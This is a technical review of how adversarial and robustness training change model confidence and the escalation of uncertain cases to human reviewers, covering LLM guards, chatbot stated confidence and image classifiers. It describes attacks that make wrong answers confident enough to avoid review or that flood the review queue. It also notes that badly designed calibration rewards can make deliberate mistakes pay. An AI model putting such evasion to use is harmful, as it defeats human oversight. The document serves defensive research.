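Contextual calibration divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives to an empty input, then rescales them to sum to 1. It needs no labelled data. WildGuard rates a single space as 99.5% safe, so the method divides its "safe" probabilities by 0.995 and its "unsafe" ones by 0.005. A prompt that WildGuard rated 99% safe then becomes 67% unsafe. This reduced expected calibration error to 0.2% or less on the two datasets of only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the dataset of mostly safe prompts.

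Guards can also be unreliable when they classify replies. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave a blank reply a 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones, although a blank reply can't be harmful. Its scores evidently depended on the prompt as well as the reply.

### When overconfidence looks like robustness

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that a text classifier can appear robust only because it is extremely overconfident. Many attacks on text try small changes and keep those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. If the model is almost 100% confident whatever the text says, the attack can't identify which changes help and often fails.

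They showed this with DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Dividing its logits by a very small temperature raised its confidence without changing its answers, yet its accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose from 20% to 59%. An attacker who can see the logits can undo this gain by rescaling them to normal confidence, searching for a word replacement that causes a wrong answer, and submitting the altered text to the original model.

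Training can cause the same problem by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, scales every training update to the same size. This scaling pushed the model's confidence to almost 100%, and did the same when added to otherwise ordinary training.

| DeBERTa on film reviews | Average confidence, attacked text | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
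| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 20.4% | not tested |
| Same model, confidence raised | 99.95% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training, scaled updates | 99.93% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 99.91% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Without the scaling step, DDi-AT's average confidence on attacked text was 86%, about the same as with ordinary training. The overconfidence was therefore caused by the scaled updates rather than the adversarial examples.

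DDi-AT is three times as accurate under attack as ordinary training, but a test of accuracy alone would not show that the model would be almost useless for deciding which texts to escalate to humans. Its confidence on attacked texts averages 99.91%, so at most 1.8% of them can fall below a threshold of 95%. Of 1,000 attacked texts, the model gets about 389 wrong, and at least 371 of those errors would reach no reviewer, even before the attacker rescales the model's outputs.

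Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include this rescaling. They also found that training with a very high temperature gave real robustness. With scaled updates, it raised accuracy after rescaling from 21.4% to 31.5% and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by about one percentage point.

### Before and after adversarial training

Few studies seem to have directly tested a language model's calibration before and after adversarial training. Raina and colleagues come closest by comparing average confidence in DeBERTa models trained without scaled updates. One adversarial training method, based on projected gradient descent, alters the numbers that represent each word. The other, ASCC, keeps those alterations within mixtures of a word's synonyms.

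| DeBERTa on film reviews | Ordinary | Projected gradient descent | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original text | 89.0% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Average confidence, original text | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy, attacked text | 20.4% | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| Average confidence, attacked text | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.0% |

Robustness training barely changed the models' confidence. On original text, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 8.1 percentage points to between 9.3 and 9.7. On attacked text, it shrank from 65.6 points to between 60.6 and 63.5, because the models made fewer errors. Image classifiers trained with small perturbation budgets showed the same pattern.

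Some of these differences are hardly larger than the variation between training runs, and averages can't show whether the ranking of errors changed. DeBERTa is also far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. But the comparison does show that the models were still badly overconfident on attacked text after adversarial training. They were wrong about three quarters of the time, with an average confidence of 87%.

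Attackers can also target the confidence percentage that a chatbot states. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% and in some tests changed every answer that had been right. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made things worse. In a system that escalates low-confidence answers to humans, these attacks would increase reviewers' workload, although some of the extra cases would contain real errors. Obadinma and Zhu only tried to lower confidence, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could raise confidence in wrong answers enough to avoid review. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are also several generations old.

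### Letting the model decide when to escalate

An operator can also tell a language model the costs and let it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a case and the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate.

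The researchers estimated each model's built-in threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its estimated threshold was above 100%. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the right threshold is 75%. Because the models' thresholds differ so much, replacing one model with another could greatly increase either accepted errors or reviewers' workload.

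The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the accuracy figure, their escalation rates implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high.

The next table shows how often two models chose the cheaper option when an error cost four times as much as a review.

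| Model | Basic prompt | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to 100%, even on a task it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up a figure. It had learned to apply the rule but still needed an outside estimate of its chance of being right.

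Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of four open language models follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon asked the models factual questions and instructed them to abstain when their chance of being right was below the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold.

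Training one model to follow stated thresholds did not fix this. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% after Moon added a harmless request to keep replies short. A small prompt change unrelated to risk could therefore turn off almost all escalation.

Applying the threshold outside the model gave more control. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the response into a probability, and accepted the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, Moon accepted answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. But the conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one question set and applied it to a harder one at a threshold of 0.75, fewer than 75% of the accepted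 answers were correct.

### Training a separate predictor

*LLM Performance Predictors* trains and tests a separate, simple linear model that estimates whether a language model's content moderation decision is right. The estimate is based on the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it reported that the evidence or the policy was unclear. Most of the paper's authors work for Zefr.

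The clearest gain was for GPT-4o-mini on a set of about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong. The predictor reduced escalations to 148, from 331 with the best simple score, which was the gap between the two highest token probabilities. The study reports that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but this overstates the saving because its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting it.

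The number of errors each method caught can be calculated from the published F1 scores. The table recalculates the cost with each error counted once. An error counts as 1 and a review as 0.64, the ratio the study assumes.

| GPT-4o-mini | No escalation | Best simple score | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Accepted errors | 150 | 33 | 45 |
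| Total cost | 150 | 245 | 140 |

Using the predictor still costs 43% less than using the simple score, but only 7% less than having no reviewers, because reviews are so expensive here. The predictor also accepts 12 more errors than the simple score. If an error cost as much as 20 reviews, as in the earlier examples, the simple score would be slightly cheaper at these thresholds. But the predictor should be cheaper again with a stricter threshold, because it ranks errors much better (AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84).

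The predictor improved AUROC for all seven language models tested on text. On a second dataset of short videos in 12 languages, it improved AUROC for only three of nine models, although that test included just 45 errors per model. Asking the models to reason step by step before deciding made them more confident and worsened their calibration.

### Other training also changes confidence

After a language model's initial training, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and often use reinforcement learning to reward good results. These methods can affect escalation even though they are not robustness training in themselves.

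Preference training made all four model families that Moon tested more overconfident. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling removed most of the added miscalibration, and the ranking of errors stayed almost the same. An operator could therefore correct for the overconfidence by choosing a new escalation threshold.

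Reinforcement learning can damage the ranking more seriously. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems using three methods: fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, and distillation, in which the stronger model guides the smaller one's own attempts token by token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

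The AUROC column below shows how well the model's confidence before reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. The other columns show the accuracy of a vote among many attempts, first with all of them and then with only the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
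| Fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to start with more confidence on the problems it would fail, so escalating low-confidence cases before it reasoned would tend to send people the problems it could solve. Its confidence after reasoning was useful for choosing between attempts. Distillation had the opposite effect, and Li and colleagues found that later in the reasoning, the model could be more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. An operator who changes the training method may therefore need to measure confidence at a different point and choose a new threshold.

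For stated confidence, the reward itself offers one explanation for overconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the confidence stated, so a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. A better reward subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

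$$p - p\,(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. But too large a penalty can reward deliberate mistakes. If developers doubled it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average for an honest attempt, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

The effects of fine-tuning on examples are less consistent. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged in Qwen3-4B. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the effect varied widely across 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score. One extra pass through the training data could reduce a score's usefulness for rejecting errors by up to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

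A fair test of robustness training must therefore compare two language models with the same fine-tuning, rewards and number of passes through the data. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could change the models' confidence and be mistaken for an effect of robustness training.

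## Can a model be trained to be both robust and able to flag its errors?

Several training methods are meant to produce both properties. The most promising one reduces errors and improves AUGRC, but its developers tested it only on small images and against attacks that did not try to get past a confidence threshold.

The methods differ in how they adjust a model's confidence when someone alters an input. One approach lowers it for any sizeable alteration, so that the case goes to a person. Others try to keep it steady as long as the model's answer is still right, so that reviewers don't get cases the model can handle.

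### Teaching confidence to fall as the input changes

Ordinary adversarial training gives an altered image its original label with full certainty. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection*, soften the label instead. They search within the perturbation budget for the alteration $\delta$ that makes the model most confident in a wrong class, then train on the altered image with the target

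$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $y$ gives all the probability to the correct class, and $\rho$ controls how fast certainty falls as the alteration grows. An unaltered image keeps its full label, while an image altered by the whole budget gets equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, the correct class's target probability is 41% when the alteration uses a tenth of the budget and 10% when it uses half.

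A model that learns low confidence at the edge of the budget may also have low confidence beyond it, so a confidence threshold could catch larger or unfamiliar attacks. To test this, Stutz and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 99% of the clean images each model classified correctly, and searched for wrong answers with high confidence. The table gives the error rate with this threshold applied. SVHN is a benchmark of house numbers. The comparison model had adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and altered images.

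| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, within the training budget | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, twice the budget | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall change | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, twice the budget | 88.4% | 53.1% |

The method helped most against an unfamiliar attack that limits the overall change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. It did slightly worse against the familiar attack, and on CIFAR-10 it barely helped when the attack doubled the budget. Low confidence at the edge of the budget therefore doesn't reliably extend beyond it.

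The low confidence also lets anyone who can make small alterations to inputs fill the review queue, even with cases the model would get right. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* found that attacks that lower confidence affect this kind of model more than they affect a model with plain adversarial training. On clean images, calibration barely improved on CIFAR-10 and got worse on CIFAR-100. Qin and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.4% on CIFAR-10, against 2.5% for ordinary training, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, against 6.1%.

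### Softening labels for easily attacked images

Because Qin and colleagues had found the most overconfidence on easily attacked images, their training method, AR-AdaLS, softens those images' labels more. It sorts the training images into ten equal groups by how easy they are to attack, and does the same with a set of held-out images. After each pass through the training data, it updates the correct class's target $q_r$ in group $r$:

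$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - a\,\big(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r\big)$$

The average confidence and the accuracy come from the matching held-out group, and $a$ sets the size of the step. If $a$ is 0.1 and the model is 85% confident but only 75% accurate on a group, the target for that group falls by 0.01. If the model becomes underconfident, the target rises again. (Sorting the training images by confidence wouldn't work, because a network can become nearly 100% confident about all of them.)

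| ECE | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | AR-AdaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 6.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 16.7% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, distorted | 10.7% | 8.1% | 6.9% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy hardly changed on clean or distorted images, so the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. AR-AdaLS also helped networks detect images from unfamiliar classes. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, AUROC was 0.885 with AR-AdaLS and 0.832 with label smoothing.

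But AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images, so it is a way to improve calibration, not a defence against attacks. Qin and colleagues didn't combine it with adversarial training or test whether the model is less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. AR-AdaLS softens labels most in the groups where errors are most common, which should counteract some of the damage that label smoothing does to this confidence ranking. Within each group, it smooths the labels of all images equally, so some damage could remain.

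On distorted ImageNet images, averaging five networks trained separately with AR-AdaLS gave an ECE of 5.1%, worse than the 4.2% from averaging five ordinary networks. Qin and colleagues reduced it to 4.0% by choosing the soft labels according to the averaged predictions. This fits Wen and colleagues' earlier finding that averaging and soft labels can together make a model's confidence too low.

### Training against attacks on calibration

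Adversarial training protects only partly against attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) used such an attack to raise an ordinary ImageNet classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. The most damaging attack of the same size on an adversarially trained classifier raised that classifier's error from 9.0% to 13.5%.

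Another attack increased the models' confidence in whatever answer they had chosen, and this improved the calibration of the adversarially trained models. Their calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9% on ImageNet and from 20.7% to 11.9% on CIFAR-10. These models must therefore have been underconfident on many clean images, as expected from the one-input example.

Emde and colleagues propose adversarial calibration training. It searches for the alterations that make calibration worst across a batch of images, then trains the model to give the correct labels anyway:

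$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_n+\gamma_n^*),\,y_n\big), \qquad \gamma^* = \arg\max_{\|\gamma_n\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{calibration}}$$

One version measures calibration with an approximation of ECE. The other uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

They also calculate how bad calibration could become under any attack of a given size. For this they use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's predictions. The mathematics then guarantees, with high probability, that no alteration up to a certain size can change the combined answer. It also gives a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence an attacker could produce. The Brier score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence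 and every wrong answer its highest:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

No such formula exists for ECE, because changing an answer's confidence can move it to a different bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. The search might miss it, so their worst-case ECE is an estimate and not a guarantee.

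The table compares models with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of answers that are right and that no attack of the given size can change.

| Size of attack | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, Brier version | Worst ECE, ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
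| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The method improves calibration most under large attacks, where the remaining error is still far too high to trust a threshold. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting model and kept the best results. However, they report that further ordinary adversarial training did not achieve the same calibration.

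The confidence limits may be more useful for escalation than the calibration estimate. If attacks of a given size cannot change a wrong answer, and its upper confidence limit under those attacks is below the threshold, none of them can get it accepted. With labelled cases, an operator could calculate an upper bound on accepted errors by counting the wrong answers whose upper limit reaches the threshold and adding every case whose answer is not guaranteed to stay the same. Counting the cases whose lower limit is below the threshold gives a similar bound on escalations. Emde and colleagues report neither count.

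### Protecting reviewers from unnecessary work

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* concentrates on right answers with too little confidence. Its attack looks for an alteration $\delta$ that minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\text{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,\tfrac{1}{K}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target. The first term keeps the model's answer correct, and the second pulls the class probabilities towards being equal. With ten classes and $\lambda = 5$, the minimum gives the correct class 25% and every other class 8.3%. The model is still right, but its confidence is low enough that the case would be escalated under any sensible threshold. Inverse adversarial training adds these images to the training data with their correct labels, so the model learns to be more confident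 about them.

Combined with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the method kept about the same accuracy under attack and resisted attempts to lower confidence. This evidence is preliminary because the paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, and the formula for its calibration score has the opposite sign from the one the text describes. The paper also doesn't measure whether training also raises confidence in wrong answers, which would let more errors skip human review.

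Images designed to make one network underconfident had almost no such effect on two others, so an attacker who can't inspect the operator's model may find it hard to flood reviewers this way.

### Keeping the evidence steady under attack

Sournac and colleagues, whose benchmark found that newer robustness methods often rank errors worse, designed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) to address the problem. The network gives each class an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more, and converts it into probabilities:

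$$\alpha_k = e_k+1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

Suppose an image gets evidence of 8 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The values of $\alpha$ are 9, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. With no evidence, each class would get a probability of one third.

The values of $\alpha$ also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves. In the example, the probability of cat has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. If the values were 90, 20 and 10, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be only 0.04, because more total evidence reduces the uncertainty about the probabilities.

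Training combines two goals:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y) + \beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\,\log\alpha'\big)\Big]$$

The first term applies to the clean image, rewarding probability on the correct class and penalising evidence for the wrong ones. For the second term, training searches within the budget for the alteration that changes $\log\alpha$ the most, whether or not the model's answer changes. The altered image has values $\alpha'$, and $D$ measures how far they are from the original values. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

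Limiting the drift also limits changes in the probabilities. If no $\log\alpha_k$ moves by more than $r$, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$. With $r = 0.1$, a probability of 75% can't fall below 61%. An attack can then move a case across the threshold only if it was already fairly close.

Like the TRADES penalty, the drift penalty doesn't use the label, so it can preserve confident mistakes. Only the clean loss counters these mistakes, by discouraging evidence for wrong classes during training.

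### Fewer errors, but not a better ranking than plain adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy over clean and attacked images, compared with 70.3% for TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, the best earlier compromise. AUGRC fell from 0.077 to 0.065. EV-AT also beat IKL-AT on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but IKL-AT was better on CIFAR-100 with the larger network and basic augmentation, with an AUGRC of 0.175 against 0.180.

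Plain adversarial training is the harder baseline to beat on error ranking because it had the highest AUROC of the earlier methods on clean and distorted images. The next table uses the larger network with basic augmentation on CIFAR-10.

| | Plain adversarial training | EV-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| AUROC, clean | 0.868 | 0.857 |
| AUGRC, clean | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Accuracy, AutoAttack | 51.6% | 55.4% |
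| AUROC, AutoAttack | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| AUGRC, AutoAttack | 0.123 | 0.107 |

EV-AT has the better AUGRC because it makes fewer errors, but plain adversarial training ranks its errors slightly better. Its AUROC, averaged over clean and attacked images, was higher than EV-AT's with three of the four augmentation schemes. EV-AT's lower error rate still means that fewer errors get past review. In the earlier bell-curve example, reviewing 315 of every 1,000 clean images left about 30 accepted errors with plain adversarial training. The same calculation gives about 24 for EV-AT.

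Sournac and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. With AugMix augmentation, IKL-AT had an average AUGRC of 0.085. EV-AT with an ordinary loss on clean images reached 0.079, and the full method reached 0.067. This suggests about two thirds of the improvement comes from the evidence-based loss on clean images. Using an ordinary attack during training, instead of searching for alterations that change the evidence, gave an even lower AUGRC of 0.064 with almost the same accuracy, so the search was not essential.

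Removing the drift penalty reduced average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%. Robustness should disappear without the penalty, because nothing else in the objective uses altered images. But accuracy on clean images was also only 39%, far below what an ordinary network achieves. Something else probably went wrong in that training run, so the result exaggerates what the penalty contributes.

### The missing attack on the uncertainty score

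None of the test attacks Sournac and colleagues list targeted the model's uncertainty score. AutoAttack and projected gradient descent try to make the model wrong. To get past a threshold for escalation, an attacker needs an answer that is both wrong and confident. Stutz and colleagues searched for such answers in their test.

This can make a large difference because AutoAttack can stop as soon as the answer changes, when the model may still rate two classes as almost equally likely. Such errors are easy to escalate. If the attack continued until the wrong answer passed the threshold, more errors might go unflagged. EV-AT trains against an attack that targets the evidence, but that doesn't show how well the finished model resists such an attack. Sournac and colleagues cite earlier work in which evidence-based classifiers made overconfident errors under attack.

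The score used to rank answers also affects the comparison. The supplement repeats some tests with entropy as the score for every method. On clean CIFAR-10 images with Cutout, EV-AT's AUGRC rose from 0.0264 in the main results to 0.0285, while the other methods' values did not change, so EV-AT's main results seem to rely partly on a different score. With entropy for all methods, its AUGRC under 100 steps of projected gradient descent was 0.131, only slightly better than the 0.134 for TRADES with weight perturbation.

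### Adjusting a model that already exists

An operator can also keep the robust classifier unchanged and choose its threshold using altered copies of labelled images, not just clean ones. This can take a lot of reviewer time. In the one-input example, keeping the ordinary model's selective risk to 10% after a shift of 0.5 would require raising its threshold from 0.8 to about 0.973, which would increase escalations on clean inputs from 334 to 786 per 1,000 cases.

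A separate model can be more selective than a single strict threshold. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) use simulated alterations of the training data to train a second network to reject cases where the classifier's confidence is unreliable. The aim is for confidence to be calibrated among the accepted answers, so the network may accept an answer with 60% confidence if such answers are right 60% of the time. An operator who wants few errors also needs a confidence threshold.

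*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, by Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), instead fine-tunes the classifier on ordinary examples while lowering its confidence on a second set. For selective prediction, the second set consists of held-out cases the model got wrong. This suits escalation better than most calibration methods do, because it targets the model's own errors. It works best when those errors resemble the ones the model will make in use. For a robust classifier, a developer could include errors on distorted and attacked images, though new kinds of attack might still produce confident mistakes.

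### A test before and after robustness training

A developer can test whether robustness training has harmed escalation by training two models that differ only in that training. Both need the same architecture, data, augmentation and label smoothing, and each needs several training runs. The developer sets each model's threshold on clean validation data so that both escalate the same number of clean cases, then leaves the thresholds fixed. If the operator plans to keep the old threshold for the robustness-trained model, the developer should test that threshold too.

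Both models then process five kinds of input: clean, distorted, attacked within the training budget, attacked beyond it, and attacked in a way that training did not cover. For each kind, the developer counts accepted errors and escalations per 1,000 cases. The developer should use one set of attacks to find wrong answers above the threshold and another to push right answers below it. Accurate counts need large samples. If the true rate is 8 accepted errors per 1,000 cases, an estimate from 1,000 cases will typically be off by about 3 per 1,000, and an estimate from 10,000 cases by about 1 per 1,000.

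The earlier example, with one strong feature and ten weak ones, is simple enough that the test's results can be calculated. Each model's threshold is set to escalate 200 of every 1,000 clean cases. The distortion adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every feature. The attacks shift all features by 0.5 (the training budget) or 0.75, and the new attack shifts only the strong feature, by 1.5.

| Inputs, per 1,000 | Ordinary: escalated | Ordinary: accepted errors | Adversarial: escalated | Adversarial: accepted errors |
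|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 8 | 200 | 79 |
| Distorted | 238 | 44 | 180 | 159 |
| Attack within budget | 575 | 195 | 285 | 180 |
| Attack beyond budget | 469 | 466 | 311 | 254 |
| New attack | 477 | 69 | 285 | 534 |

Under the attack within the budget, adversarial training reduces errors before review from 475 to 309. But accepted errors fall only from 195 to 180, because the ordinary model loses confidence under this attack and escalates twice as many cases. The new attack is much worse for the adversarially trained model, which relies entirely on the feature that the attacker changes.

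An operator can also use these counts to decide whether the training is worthwhile. Suppose an accepted error costs 100, a review costs 5, and every input is either clean or attacked within the budget. At these thresholds, the adversarially trained model costs about 7,100 more per 1,000 clean cases and saves about 2,900 per 1,000 attacked ones. It is cheaper only if more than about 71% of inputs are attacks.
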